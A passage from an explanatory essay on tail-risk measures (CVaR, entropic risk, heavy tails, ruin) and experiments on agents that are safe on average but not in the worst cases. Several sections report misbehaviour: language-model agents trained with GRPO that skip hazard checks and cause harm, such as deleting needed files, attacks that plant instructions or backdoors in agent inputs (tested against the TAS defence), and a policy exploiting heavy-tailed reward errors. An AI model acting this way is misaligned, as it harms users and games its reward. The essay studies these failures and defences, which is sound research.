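which is better than 0, so it plans to gamble. But if it does reach the fork and applies the same rule again, the worst 10% of the remaining cases are those in which the gamble fails. The gamble now scores −2, and the agent takes the 0 instead. It has learned nothing that it had not allowed for in the plan.

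An agent that minimises conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) may later abandon the plan it first chose. An agent that maximises expected value never does this, because an average of averages is the overall average. CVaR has no such rule, as *Optimal Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk in Continuous Time* (2015) points out, though entropic risk does, because it is the logarithm of an average. This inconsistency matters for safety because the agent may not follow a plan that people approved for its low tail risk.

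One remedy is to bind the agent to its original plan, which requires it to adjust its tail fraction as it goes. In Gagne and Dayan's example, the fraction rises from 10% to 100% at the fork, because every case there was already in the original tail. An observer who saw only the agent's behaviour at the fork would think it was indifferent to risk.

Another remedy is to nest the measure. The agent calculates the CVaR of its last step, treats the result as a certain loss when it calculates the CVaR of the step before, and so on back to the start. The plan that looks best at the beginning still looks best later. *Risk-Averse Approximate Dynamic Programming with Quantile-Based Risk Measures* (2015) cites a 2010 proof by Andrzej Ruszczyński that measures that are consistent over time can be written in this nested form, so the designer can choose the measure for each step but can't easily avoid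 the nesting.

Nesting can make an agent extremely cautious. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice*, consider a reward of 1 at the end of a series of steps, each with a 5% chance of ending the series before the reward. At a tail fraction of 10%, that chance fills half the tail, so a nested planner treats it as 50%. After ten steps, the true chance of collecting the reward is about 60%, but the planner values the reward as if that chance were about 0.1%. In another of their examples, a nested planner accepts a sure loss of 4 to avoid an extremely remote chance of losing 5. For the agent in the running example, the nested 1% CVaR of a million independent tasks is a loss of 49 million, while the 1% CVaR calculated directly on the total is a gain of about 360,000.

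Gagne and Dayan also simulated planners crossing a grid past a lava pit. At the same tail fraction, the nested planner took by far the longest detour. The planner that kept to its original measure of risk started on a riskier route and became more careful towards the end, because after each danger it survived, it planned for a smaller and worse part of the remaining tail.

A policy's consistency over time is no evidence that it is safe. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) constructs nested risk measures under which a given policy is consistent, provided no other policy is uniformly better. A designer could therefore justify many different policies by choosing a measure under which each is consistent.

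### Buchak's theory

The measures so far come from finance, where people use them without asking whether a rational person may give extra weight to bad outcomes. Expected utility theory allows this only by letting a person treat each further unit of loss as worse than the last. The person must still weight every outcome by its probability. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that this requirement is too strict.

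In Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, a person starts from the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much. For a gamble with a worse outcome x₁ and a better outcome x₂, which has probability p, the value is

u(x₁) + r(p) × (u(x₂) − u(x₁)).

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the person gives less weight to improvements that are not certain. With utility equal to the number of units, the agent's value per task is then

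−5,000 + 0.9999² × 5,001 ≈ −0.0002,

so this person is almost exactly indifferent between using the agent and doing nothing. Squaring p roughly doubles the weight of a rare bad outcome. When utility is proportional to gains and r curves upward in this way, Buchak's formula is a spectral measure with its sign reversed.

The main objection is that the theory violates the independence axiom, which requires that a choice between two gambles not depend on the part they have in common. Suppose someone with r(p) = p² draws one of 100 tickets:

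| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 200 | 100 | 99 |
| A, without the common prize | 100 | 100 | 0 | 1.2 |
| B, without the common prize | 0 | 200 | 0 | 2 |

This person prefers A to B when tickets 12–100 pay 100, but prefers B to A when those tickets pay nothing. It seems irrational for the preference to depend on those tickets, since they pay the same whichever gamble the person chooses. Many people make choices of this kind, which the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953.

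Buchak replies that people who follow the axiom cannot care about features of a gamble as a whole, such as its minimum. A guarantees 100 only when the common prize is included, and without that guarantee it loses its main attraction. Buchak holds that rational people choose suitable means to their ends, and that they may reasonably differ on how much a better worst case is worth compared with a better best case.

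This is a good answer to the charge that the choices make no sense, but it leaves a practical problem. Suppose the person chooses A over B, then learns that the ticket is among the first 11. A is still worth 100, but B is now worth about 165, so the person wants to switch to B. If the ticket is among the other 89, the two gambles pay the same. The person can therefore foresee that the information will lead to a choice that looks worse today, and may prefer not to receive it. Buchak accepted in 2010 that it can be rational to decline free evidence for this reason. This would be worrying in an agent that is supposed to check for danger before it acts, though it may be tolerable in a person.

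An agent also usually takes risks for other people, whose attitudes may differ. Buchak has proposed that anyone deciding for a person whose attitude to risk they don't know should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. The agent in the running example would fail that standard if an attitude even slightly more cautious than r(p) = p² is reasonable.

### What people must supply

Every measure takes the size of each loss as given, so someone must first decide how many successful tasks it takes to outweigh an injury or a bankruptcy, and whether a tenth bankruptcy is as bad as the first. If the catastrophe should have counted as 50,000 instead of 5,000, the agent's 1% CVaR would be 499 instead of 49, while its 1% VaR would still be −1. CVaR also requires a finite mean, which some heavy-tailed losses do not have.

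The choice of tail fraction makes as much difference as the size of the loss. The agent's CVaR is 4 at a tail fraction of 10%, 49 at 1%, 499 at 0.1% and 5,000 at 0.01%. Acerbi says that financial arguments alone do not favour any particular set of weights, which express the investor's attitude to risk. These attitudes seem to vary widely. Gagne and Dayan analysed the choices of 792 people in a game with uncertain rewards. A model based on CVaR described about 40% of the players better than one based on averages, and many of those players behaved as if their tail fraction was below 20%. Their choices in a game don't show which tail fraction is right for a system that could kill someone.

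People can settle the scale of loss and the tail fraction by argument or vote, but they have to estimate the probabilities from evidence, which is especially hard for rare events in a chaotic environment. Chaos can make the frequencies of common outcomes very regular, as with Poincaré's needle, but estimating a frequency of 1 in 10,000 takes either long records or a very good model. The records will be incomplete, because nobody can trace a loss back to the agent's action beyond the prediction horizon, and they may come from conditions that are about to change. Models can also miss rare events. A typical weather forecast of 50 runs has only a 0.5% chance of containing an event that happens once in 10,000 runs. More runs help only if the model represents the tail correctly. Good ordinary forecasts do not guarantee that small differences grow realistically in a model, since some AI weather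 models forecast well without a butterfly effect.

According to the symmetry argument, people only need to know how much the agent changes the odds of a disaster. But if the agent raises the risk of a disaster from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 10,000, people may not be able to detect the change for years, because similar disasters also happen without the agent.

Even small errors in the probabilities can make an estimate of CVaR far too low. Pariente and Indelman (2025), in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*, calculate how far the true CVaR can exceed an estimate when the estimated probability of exceeding any given loss may be too low by up to ε. If ε is 0.1 percentage points, the agent's 1% CVaR could be as high as 549 instead of the estimated 49. Once ε reaches the tail fraction, here 1%, the only guaranteed upper limit on CVaR is the worst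 possible loss.

Simeone describes three ways to act when the probabilities are unknown. One is to calibrate a predictor, so that events it gives a 1% probability happen 1% of the time. Calibration is not enough to prevent catastrophes, because a predictor that gives every task in the running example a risk of 1 in 10,000 is perfectly calibrated but never identifies a dangerous task. Another is to average over possible models, weighted by how well they fit the data, but when catastrophes are rare, the data hardly distinguish between those models.

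The third approach is to consider a set of plausible distributions and prepare for the worst of them. If the agent's catastrophe rate could be anywhere from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 2,000, its mean could be anywhere from +0.75 to −1.5, and a cautious user would reject the agent. Föllmer and Weber show that a large class of risk measures works this way and doesn't need a single probability model as a starting point. But someone has to choose the set, and if nobody has thought of a particular kind of catastrophe, every distribution in the set may give it a probability of zero.

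## Experiments on agents that are safe on average

Most training methods count a rare disaster only by how much it changes the average result. Researchers have recently measured the worst-case behaviour of agents trained this way, and have tried training agents on tail measures, which focus on the worst outcomes. The worst cases were often very bad, even when the average was acceptable. Training on tail measures helped when an agent could find behaviour that was both safe and useful, but it did little when the agent couldn't find such behaviour or had too few bad cases to learn from.

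### Budgets for average cost

In constrained reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error over many episodes, each of which is one complete attempt at a task. An episode produces a total reward R, called the return, and a total cost C, such as the number of steps that a robot spends in a forbidden area. The agent has to

maximise E[R] while keeping E[C] ≤ d,

where E stands for the average over episodes and d is the budget. Many methods turn the budget into a price λ. The agent maximises E[R] − λ(E[C] − d), and the training program raises λ while the average cost is over budget and lowers it when the cost is under.

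Tetteh and Fleming (2026) give an example in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* with a budget of 25 for average cost. An agent has no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other 10. Its average cost is 10, well within the budget, but the average over its worst 10% of episodes (its 10% CVaR) is 100. An agent with a cost of 10 in every episode has the same average, so λ does not distinguish between them.

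Since costs are never negative, the average cost over the worst tenth of episodes can be at most ten times the overall average, and this agent reaches that maximum. Designers could therefore guarantee a worst-tenth average of no more than 25 by holding the overall average to 2.5, provided the agent could still do its task under that limit.

### Robots among hazards

Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard methods on three navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a common set of simulated tests. A robot has to reach goals or press buttons among hazards, and it incurs a cost for each violation at each of up to 1,000 steps. They ran every trained agent for 100 episodes and called it tail-safe if its ten worst episodes had an average cost of at most 25. On the easiest task, the results were:

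| Method | Return | Average cost | Average cost in the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

On the other two tasks, the worst-tenth averages were between 246 and 455. Across all three tasks, they were 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget.

Only CPO was safe on average, and its return was about a ninth of that of the best methods. The others exceeded even the average cost limit they were supposed to meet, so the table is partly evidence that these methods fail to meet their own target. A later test on a pushing task shows the contrast between average and tail more clearly. One agent's cost averaged 20 over all episodes and 204 over the worst tenth, so practically all of its cost came from that tenth.

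Tetteh and Fleming then examined 38 training runs that used four kinds of tighter constraint:

- The agent pursued its task only where it predicted that it could stay safe.
- The agent could see how much of the episode's budget remained, and incurred a penalty once it had overspent.
- The price λ depended on the tail of the costs in the ten most recent episodes.
- The agent predicted a whole distribution of future costs for each action and avoided actions with a bad tail.

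All four failed in the same way. As the penalties grew, the return fell towards zero, but the worst-tenth cost stayed above about 130 and often rose. This is surprising, because an agent that stops doing its task might be expected to avoid hazards. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the hazards lie where the task requires the robot to go. Alternatively, a robot that no longer does the task may sometimes stop inside a hazard and incur a cost at every remaining step. Costs did build up over long stretches in the worst navigation episodes that Tetteh and Fleming traced.

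### Where the tail could be made safe

The results were much better on four locomotion tasks, in which a simulated body has to run or hop without exceeding a speed limit. Tetteh and Fleming's own agent, OQ-SAC, penalises actions according to the worst quarter of their predicted costs. It was tail-safe in every run on three of the tasks and in four of five runs on the fourth. On HalfCheetah, a running task, its return was 2,868, with no cost even in its worst episodes. PPO-Lagrangian's return was 3,146, with a cost of 581 in its worst tenth of episodes, so OQ-SAC kept its tail safe with a return only about 9% lower.

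The tail measure turned out to be unnecessary. A version of OQ-SAC that penalised the average predicted cost was also tail-safe on both tasks tested. In single runs, SAC-Lagrangian became tail-safe on the same two tasks with its average budget lowered from 25 to 10 or 5, though its return on HalfCheetah was then only 1,693.

Tetteh and Fleming attribute the difference to how often an agent's episodes are both safe and rewarding. On HalfCheetah, all of OQ-SAC's episodes stayed within budget, with a median return of 2,931. On one navigation task, its safe episodes earned almost nothing. On another, some safe episodes earned a high return, but only 7% of episodes were safe. A plausible reason is that a runner can obey a speed limit anywhere by slowing down, while a robot may have no safe route to its goal.

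This explanation is partly true by definition, since an agent with a safe tail and a high return must have mostly safe, rewarding episodes. Designers can still use it as a check before they tighten a constraint, but counting only the safe episodes is not enough. One agent stayed within budget in 94% of episodes, yet the worst tenth averaged a cost of 116, so its six unsafe episodes must have averaged at least 177.

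The study can't separate the effect of safe, rewarding episodes from other differences between the two kinds of task, because every success was in locomotion and every failure in navigation. Tetteh and Fleming tried to isolate that effect by varying the number of hazards in one navigation task. The cost in the worst tenth of episodes rose from 41 with 1 hazard to 82 with 4, 177 with 8 and 397 with 16, but each figure comes from a single training run, and a run with 2 hazards did not fit the pattern. Most of the other results come from three runs, with ten episodes in the worst tenth of each. The catastrophes in the running example also require a much stricter standard than the worst tenth of episodes.

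### Training on the worst episodes

One experiment seems to show that tail training can make catastrophes more common. In *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response*, Silva (2026) trained teams of five agents to defend a simulated company network against a scripted attacker. Silva counted an episode as catastrophic if its average alert level exceeded 8.

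| Defender | Episodes | Mean return | Mean return in the worst 10% | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 200 | −3,937 | −6,226 | 0.015 |
| CVaR training | 100 | −5,131 | −6,509 | 0.090 |
| Random actions | 140 | −5,149 | −6,737 | 0.107 |
| Hard constraint | 600 | −6,992 | −9,694 | 0.000 |
| No action | 140 | −6,792 | −8,984 | 0.000 |

The catastrophe rate was six times as high with CVaR training as with ordinary training. But the CVaR agents did about as well as agents that acted at random, which suggests that they had learned very little, not that they had learned to take risks. CVaR training uses only the worst tenth of the episodes in each batch, or a single episode if the batch is small. In a batch of eight, the size Silva gives for a related agent, it would ignore seven episodes. Silva also concludes that the agents had not yet seen enough varied episodes.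 The result comes from one training run, and the catastrophe rates of agents trained without any tail objective ranged from 0 to 0.12.

The constrained agents had a budget of 50 machine restorations per episode and smaller budgets for unjustified restorations and firewall changes. Training penalized each of these actions, and a separate rule blocked any kind of action once its budget had run out. These agents exceeded the restoration budget in 0.3% of episodes, while every agent that learned without constraints exceeded it in every episode. The constrained agents had no catastrophes in 600 episodes, but their average return was about 3,000 points lower.

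However, agents that did nothing also had no catastrophes and no restorations, and they had better returns on average and in the worst tenth of episodes. The constraint therefore prevented harm without producing a useful defender. Oddly, an undefended network never had a catastrophe, which suggests that the alert level is a poor measure of the damage.

### Hidden hazards in ordinary requests

Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TAP*, found stronger evidence that training on averages can increase harm by language-model agents. They studied harmless requests that an agent can usually carry out directly. Occasionally a hidden fact makes the direct route harmful. For example, an agent asked to free up disk space might delete files the user still needs. The agent can discover the hazard by checking first, but each check slightly reduces its reward. Their benchmark, SafeTask, contains 1,295 such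 tasks, with a hazard in 12.4% of episodes on average. They also adapted CAPE-Bench, a set of task pairs in which the two tasks differ only in a hidden fact.

Dong and colleagues trained the agents with GRPO, a common method in which a model attempts the same task several times and learns to favour the attempts that score above the group's average. They compared GRPO with their own tail-aware method, TAP. The table shows the share of hazardous episodes in which the agent caused harm.

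| Model and test | Before training | After GRPO | After TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, SafeTask | 91.6% | 99.7% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, CAPE-Bench | 31.2% | 86.3% | 0.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B, SafeTask | 84.8% | 99.3% | 81.6% |
| OLMo-3-7B, CAPE-Bench | 34.4% | 86.1% | 27.9% |

Multiplying the penalty for harm by four or eight did not solve the problem, because GRPO rescales the scores within each group of attempts. Suppose seven of eight attempts score about 1 and the other causes a disaster. After rescaling, the disaster scores about −2.65 and each of the others about +0.38, whether the disaster originally scored −10 or −10,000.

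This makes the study weaker evidence against judging by averages than it first appears. An agent that maximised its average reward would start to check once the penalty was large enough. GRPO barely responds to the size of the penalty, so the failure to check is partly due to the training method. Dong and colleagues put more weight on users' aversion to risk, which makes a risky agent worth less to users than its average reward suggests. Their explanation fits the original penalties, under which acting directly earned more on average than checking.

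TAP keeps the rescaling but weights attempts exponentially by how badly they scored, which is a form of entropic risk. In the group of eight, the disaster would score about −6.9 instead of −2.65. TAP therefore pushes the model away from the disaster harder, although it still treats −10 and −10,000 the same in such a group. It reduced usefulness only slightly: on SafeTask, Qwen3-8B completed 99.0% of the hazard-free episodes after TAP and 99.7% after GRPO.

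The trained agents were still far from safe. Qwen3-8B caused harm in two thirds of hazardous SafeTask episodes, or roughly 8% of all episodes. Dong and colleagues raised the share of hazardous episodes to 40% during training and corrected for this in the calculation. They could do this only because they could switch the hazards on, which developers can't do with a hazard nobody has thought of.

Entropic risk has also worked outside language models. In *Beyond Expectation*, Jonnalagadda (2026) proved that the nested form of entropic risk gives a unique optimal value function, and reported results competitive with established methods on several control tasks.

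Others have used CVaR to make language models less toxic. Ordinary fine-tuning from human feedback maximises the average reward over all sampled responses. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the risk-averse version as maximising the average over the worst fraction of them. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) applied this to two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. Training began with all the data and only a mild emphasis on bad responses, so that the models learned the task first. This gradual start avoids the problem that probably spoiled Silva's CVaR training, where the agents learned only from their worst episodes from the beginning. The resulting models did better than ordinarily tuned ones over all prompts, not just the toxic ones.

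### A shared budget for many steps

Designers can also limit tail risk without retraining the model. Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, built a system called TAS that screens each step of a language-model agent's work:

1. TAS samples several possible results of the next action and gives each a risk cost, using fixed rules and a second language model.
2. It takes a weighted average of the highest costs, with the most weight on the worst. This is a spectral risk measure.
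3. It compares this number with what remains of a single budget for the whole task.
4. If the number is too high, TAS rejects the action, returns to the previous state and tries another. After several failures, it stops with a safe standard reply.

Because all steps share one risk budget, a risky early step leaves less of it for later steps. Separate limits for each step would allow many moderate risks to add up.

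Pan and colleagues tested TAS mainly against attackers who try to make an agent follow their instructions. The table gives the average share of successful attacks on four models in Agent Security Bench. The last column gives the results for a version of TAS that used the average cost instead of the tail.

| Where the attacker's instructions are | No defence | TAS | TAS with average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
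| In the user's request | 76.9% | 45.2% | 78.9% |
| In material that the agent reads | 48.6% | 29.7% | 46.8% |

TAS also cut the success rate of attacks that use a planted backdoor from 85.2% to 35.2%. When they were not under attack, the agents completed 63.6% of tasks with TAS and 61.8% without it. On AgentDojo, another benchmark, TAS cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o from 47.5% to 3.9%. On Agent-SafetyBench, TAS raised GPT-5.2's safety score from 0.625 to 0.908, while the best competing defence reached 0.808.

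TAS gave almost no protection when it used average costs. This may be partly because an average is lower than a tail measure, which makes the same budget looser. A fairer comparison would lower the average version's budget until both versions completed the same number of tasks. But a looser budget can't be the whole explanation, since the average version also completed fewer ordinary tasks on three of the four models.

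These experiments concern frequent failures, and nearly half of the attacks in the user's request still succeeded. The "tail" here is the worst sampled results of one action. At the recommended setting, which counts the worst 5%, TAS uses only the single worst sample if it draws fewer than 20. With so few samples, it would almost always miss a result that occurs once in 10,000 tries.

### When bad cases are scarce

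The rarer the losses that matter, the less an agent can learn from its own experience. If it trains on the worst 0.1% of 50,000 simulated runs, it has only 50 runs to learn from. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) reduced this problem with extreme value theory, which describes the typical shapes of the tails of probability distributions. The method fits a curve to all losses above a lower threshold and uses it to estimate the more extreme ones.

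Pérez Mendoza and Godin trained two agents to protect the seller of a stock option against losses. Both agents minimised the 0.1% CVaR, but one estimated it from only the observed worst cases and the other used the fitted curve. On 100,000 new runs, both had an average loss of −1.31 (a small gain), and their largest losses were similar. The researchers then simulated 3,000 runs with price rises so large that they normally occur once in 1,000 runs. The average loss was 17.49 for the agent trained on observed cases and 10.03 for the other, a difference that ordinary tests would not have revealed.

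The fitted curve helped with every size of training set from 50,000 to 400,000 runs. But the simulated market had the same rules in training and testing, including the sudden price jumps that caused the extreme losses, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent could prepare for a kind of loss its simulator leaves out.

For some rare failures, a tail measure adds nothing to the average as a way to rank agents. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) shows that if results below the maximum are rarer than the tail fraction, CVaR moves exactly with the mean. The running example meets this condition at a tail fraction of 1%. If only the catastrophe rate varies and stays below 1%,

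1% CVaR = 100 × (expected loss) + 99.

Any change that improves one number then improves the other. One can improve while the other worsens when safety reduces ordinary gains, for example because the agent has to run a check that lowers its gain on every task. A perfect check raises the average only if it lowers the gain by less than 0.5 per task, but it raises the 1% CVaR even if it lowers the gain by up to about 50.

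Tail measures are also useful when the bad cases come from attackers. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested agents against many trained attackers and found that attackers that work against one defence often fail against others. An agent may therefore do well against most attackers but fail catastrophically against a few, so the study recommends reporting the minimum return and the CVaR over attackers.

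### Chaotic environments

There seems to be no published experiment that trains or tests agents in a chaotic environment against a tail criterion. The closest work, *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz, 2026), studies agents that learn the whole distribution of possible returns instead of only its average. The paper proves that even in a chaotic system, two almost identical starting states can have similar distributions of returns, provided the environment or the agent's actions contain enough noise. The proof doesn't cover a fully observed system without noise.

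On some standard chaos-control problems, agents that learned distributions earned higher returns than those that learned averages. Rudd-Jones and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a distributional method did better than the alternatives at controlling high-altitude balloons, which steer by rising or sinking into different winds. An agent that has learned a distribution could in principle use it to avoid rare bad outcomes, but these comparisons measured returns, not worst cases.

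The success of the other experiments may not carry over to chaotic environments. Dong and colleagues' agents became safer largely by learning to check for a hazard that was already there, and the runners in Tetteh and Fleming's study could always slow down. Agents have no such check for chaotic catastrophes, though a tail-averse agent could still choose actions that make them less likely or less severe, or decline the task.

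## Heavy tails, irreversible losses and very small probabilities

The argument for judging an agent by its average results depends on people knowing the average and being able to recover from each loss. People may not know the average when losses have a heavy tail, and they can't recover from ruin. But fear of the worst case can also mislead people, because almost every action has a tiny chance of ending in disaster, and so does refusing to act.

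### Heavy tails

A loss L has a power-law tail if, above some minimum size m, the probability that it exceeds x is

P(L > x) = (m/x)ᵏ.

Losses ten times as large are 100 times as rare if the exponent k is 2, but only ten times as rare if k is 1. If m is the smallest possible loss, the mean loss is km/(k − 1) when k is greater than 1 and infinite otherwise.

| Exponent k | Mean loss, in units of m | Share of the mean from the worst 1% of losses | Share from the worst millionth |
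|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 5% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 2 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 22% | 1% |
| 1.1 | 11 | 66% | 28% |
| 1 | infinite | undefined | undefined |

*The St. Petersburg Paradox*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the best-known example of an infinite mean. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins 2ⁿ units if this takes n tosses. The expected prize is ½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + …, or 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which grows without limit. The average prize is usually around 10 units over a thousand games and around 20 over a million, and it does not converge as more games are played.

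A finite mean can be almost as hard to estimate. Suppose the agent in the running example still fails once in 10,000 tasks, but the size of the loss follows a power law with k = 1.1 and a minimum of about 455. The average catastrophe still costs 5,000, so the mean per task is still about +0.5. But 1% of catastrophes cost more than 30,000, and these account for two thirds of the average. It takes about a million tasks to record 100 catastrophes, and there is a 37% chance that none of them will be that large. In that case, someone using these records would, on average, estimate the cost of a catastrophe at about 1,730 and the agent's mean at +0.83. A hundred catastrophes are also too few to distinguish an exponent of 1.1 from 1, at which the expected loss would be infinite.

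Heavy tails include more than power laws. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2009) counts a tail as heavy if its probabilities fall more slowly than exponentially. By this definition, a loss with a fixed maximum size never has a heavy tail.

A chaotic system can have thin tails. In the logistic map described earlier, x is unpredictable after a few steps but always stays between 0 and 1, so a loss proportional to x is bounded. If the loss is 1/(1 − x) instead, it has a power-law tail with an exponent of ½ and an infinite mean, even though x moves in the same way. Heavy tails also occur without chaos, as in the coin game. It is hard to predict when a disaster will happen in a chaotic system, and hard to estimate the average harm from disasters if losses have a heavy tail. Whether the harm an agent causes has a heavy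 tail depends largely on how much damage one event can do, for example on how many computers run the same faulty program.

### The dismal theorem

Weitzman showed that ignorance about a model can produce a heavy tail even if the model itself has a thin one. Suppose a society's consumption growth follows a bell curve, but economists have to estimate its width from a limited number of observations. Once they allow for errors in that estimate, their forecast follows Student's t-distribution. This looks almost the same as a bell curve in the middle but has power-law tails, because the true curve might be much wider than they estimated.

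Let C be future consumption as a share of today's, and let Y = ln C. Economists often assume that an extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. With η = 2, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much to people whose consumption has fallen to a tenth. The value today of one guaranteed unit in the future is then proportional to

E[C^(−η)] = E[e^(−ηY)].

This is finite if Y follows a bell curve of known width, but infinite if Y follows a t-distribution, because as Y becomes more negative, its probability shrinks only as a power of its size, too slowly to offset the exponential growth of e^(−ηY). More observations make the probability shrink faster, but no finite number of them makes the result finite. Weitzman called this the "dismal theorem" and proved it for a wide range of distributions besides the bell curve.

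Taken literally, the theorem implies that people should give up almost everything today for a little insurance against the worst futures. Weitzman instead set a minimum level of consumption to represent the end of civilisation. The answer is then finite but depends heavily on that minimum, which depends on how much people would pay to reduce the risk of civilisation ending. If they value civilisation as they value a single life, at about 100 times a year's consumption per person, the minimum is 1% of present consumption, and if they value it ten times as highly, it is 0.1%.

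The theorem matters only where nothing else limits the damage. An agent that can only spend money, up to a limit of $5,000, has a bounded loss, however little its makers know about it. An open-ended agent with access to many shared systems is closer to Weitzman's case.

Nordhaus (2010) replied in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* that the theorem rests on very strong assumptions. Suppose planners ignore any earthquake rarer than once in 100 years and require buildings to stand 100 metres from a fault. If they then take 1,000-year and 10,000-year earthquakes into account, the safe distance may barely change, or it may approach some larger limit. The dismal theorem describes the case where the distance keeps growing, to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, so that no best policy exists.

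A heavy tail alone doesn't create this situation. If 1/C has a power-law tail with exponent k, then E[C^(−η)] is infinite only if η is at least k. Nordhaus estimated exponents from falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and found about 4.2 for all large declines and 2.4 for declines of more than 70%. Both are above the value of 2 that Weitzman used for η, but the lower estimate exceeds it by less than its standard error of 0.75. National disasters are also an uncertain guide to a worldwide one, in which no country could help the others.

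Nordhaus also objected to the assumption that the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. This assumption implies that people should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting the Earth is 1 in 10^1,000,000. An infinite expected loss also isn't enough to determine what to do. For example, if no policy could stop the worst asteroids, they shouldn't influence policy.

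Later evidence is mixed. *Testing the Dismal Theorem* estimated the tails of the social cost of carbon, which is the harm from emitting one more tonne. Two of three widely used climate-economy models did not support the theorem. The third did when it gave future harm nearly as much weight as present harm, and an analysis of previously published estimates couldn't rule the theorem out. Weitzman (2011) told critics he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details, which seems the right emphasis. Nordhaus argues persuasively that the infinity comes from the assumptions, but if people remove it by limiting the damage, the average may depend mainly on a limit they have guessed.

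### Heavy-tailed errors in a reward

Heavy tails can also defeat a safeguard in language model training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns from people's judgements to score a language model's outputs, and developers train the language model to score highly. The reward model makes mistakes, so developers usually add a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how far the language model's probabilities have moved from those of the original "base" model. They hope that staying close to the base model will keep the language model from exploiting the mistakes.

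In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that a penalty on KL divergence from the base model works if errors in the reward have a light tail but can fail completely if they have a heavy one. Suppose that the errors follow a power law with an exponent of 2, so that the base model produces outputs overrated by more than a million points only once in 10¹² attempts. If a new policy produces such outputs once in 1,000 attempts and otherwise behaves as before, its average reward rises by at least 1,000, but its KL divergence is only about 0.02. If it instead produces outputs overrated by more than 100 million points once in 10,000 attempts, the average reward rises by at least 10,000 and the divergence falls to about 0.003. The reward can therefore grow without limit while the penalty shrinks towards zero, and the model becomes no more useful. If the errors had an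 exponential tail with a typical size of one point, raising the reward by 1,000 in this way would require a divergence of about 1,000.

The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. "Catastrophic" here means that a high reward brings no benefit over the base model, which need not be a catastrophe in the ordinary sense. Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of some reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed errors, so the danger is theoretical for those models. They warn that future sources of reward may have heavy-tailed errors, because heavy tails are common in the real world.

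A quantilizer would prevent this failure. If it chooses from the best 1% of a base model's outputs, it makes no output more than 100 times as likely as the base model does, whereas the first policy above makes the overrated outputs a billion times as likely.

### Ruin

Suppose now that the first catastrophe in the running example ends everything, so the agent does no more tasks. The probability that it survives n tasks is 0.9999ⁿ, which is about 37% for 10,000 tasks and 0.005% for 100,000.

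If the first catastrophe stops the agent, the mean of +0.5 per task no longer describes what will happen. The agent completes about 10,000 tasks on average before it loses 5,000, so its mean total over 100,000 tasks is only about 5,000 instead of 49,990. An average over the whole run that includes the gains ruin prevents therefore already counts ruin as much worse than an ordinary loss. It must also include everything that ruin destroys. If the agent belongs to a company worth 50,000 units and the catastrophe bankrupts it, the mean total is about −40,000.

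### Averages over many agents and over one lifetime

An average over many people can look excellent even if nearly all of them lose. Suppose that each round of a bet raises a player's wealth by 50% or cuts it by 40%, with equal probability. Expected wealth grows by 5% a round, to about 131 times the starting amount after 100 rounds. But a typical player wins 50 rounds, loses 50 and ends with

(1.5 × 0.6)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005

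times the starting amount. Only about 14% of players end up ahead, and the enormous gains of a lucky few produce the high average.

A process is ergodic if one system's average over a long time equals the average over many copies at one moment. Wealth in this bet is not ergodic, because each result multiplies what the player has left. *Menger 1934 revisited* (2011) describes the average over copies, "provocatively", as assuming infinitely many parallel universes.

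In 1956 John Kelly worked out how gamblers should bet to make their wealth grow as fast as possible over time. In the bet above, a player who stakes everything each round loses about 5% of their wealth a round in the long run. Staking a quarter of their wealth each round would make it grow by about 0.6% a round, the highest possible rate. *Optimal leverage from non-ergodicity* (Peters, 2009) applies this reasoning to investors who borrow. As they borrow more, the growth rate of their wealth over time reaches a peak and then falls. The growth rate of their expected wealth keeps rising in proportion to how much they borrow, which can tempt them to borrow as much as possible.

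Peters's approach became known as ergodicity economics. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) suggests a useful test for any expected value, which is whether a large group really pools and shares its results. An owner who runs a million independent copies of the agent and compensates everyone they harm will receive close to the average per copy, but if a million small firms each run one copy and bear their own losses, none of them receives the average.

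The same calculation gives a minimum size for a firm that uses the agent in the running example. If its wealth is W, each task changes the logarithm of its wealth by an average of

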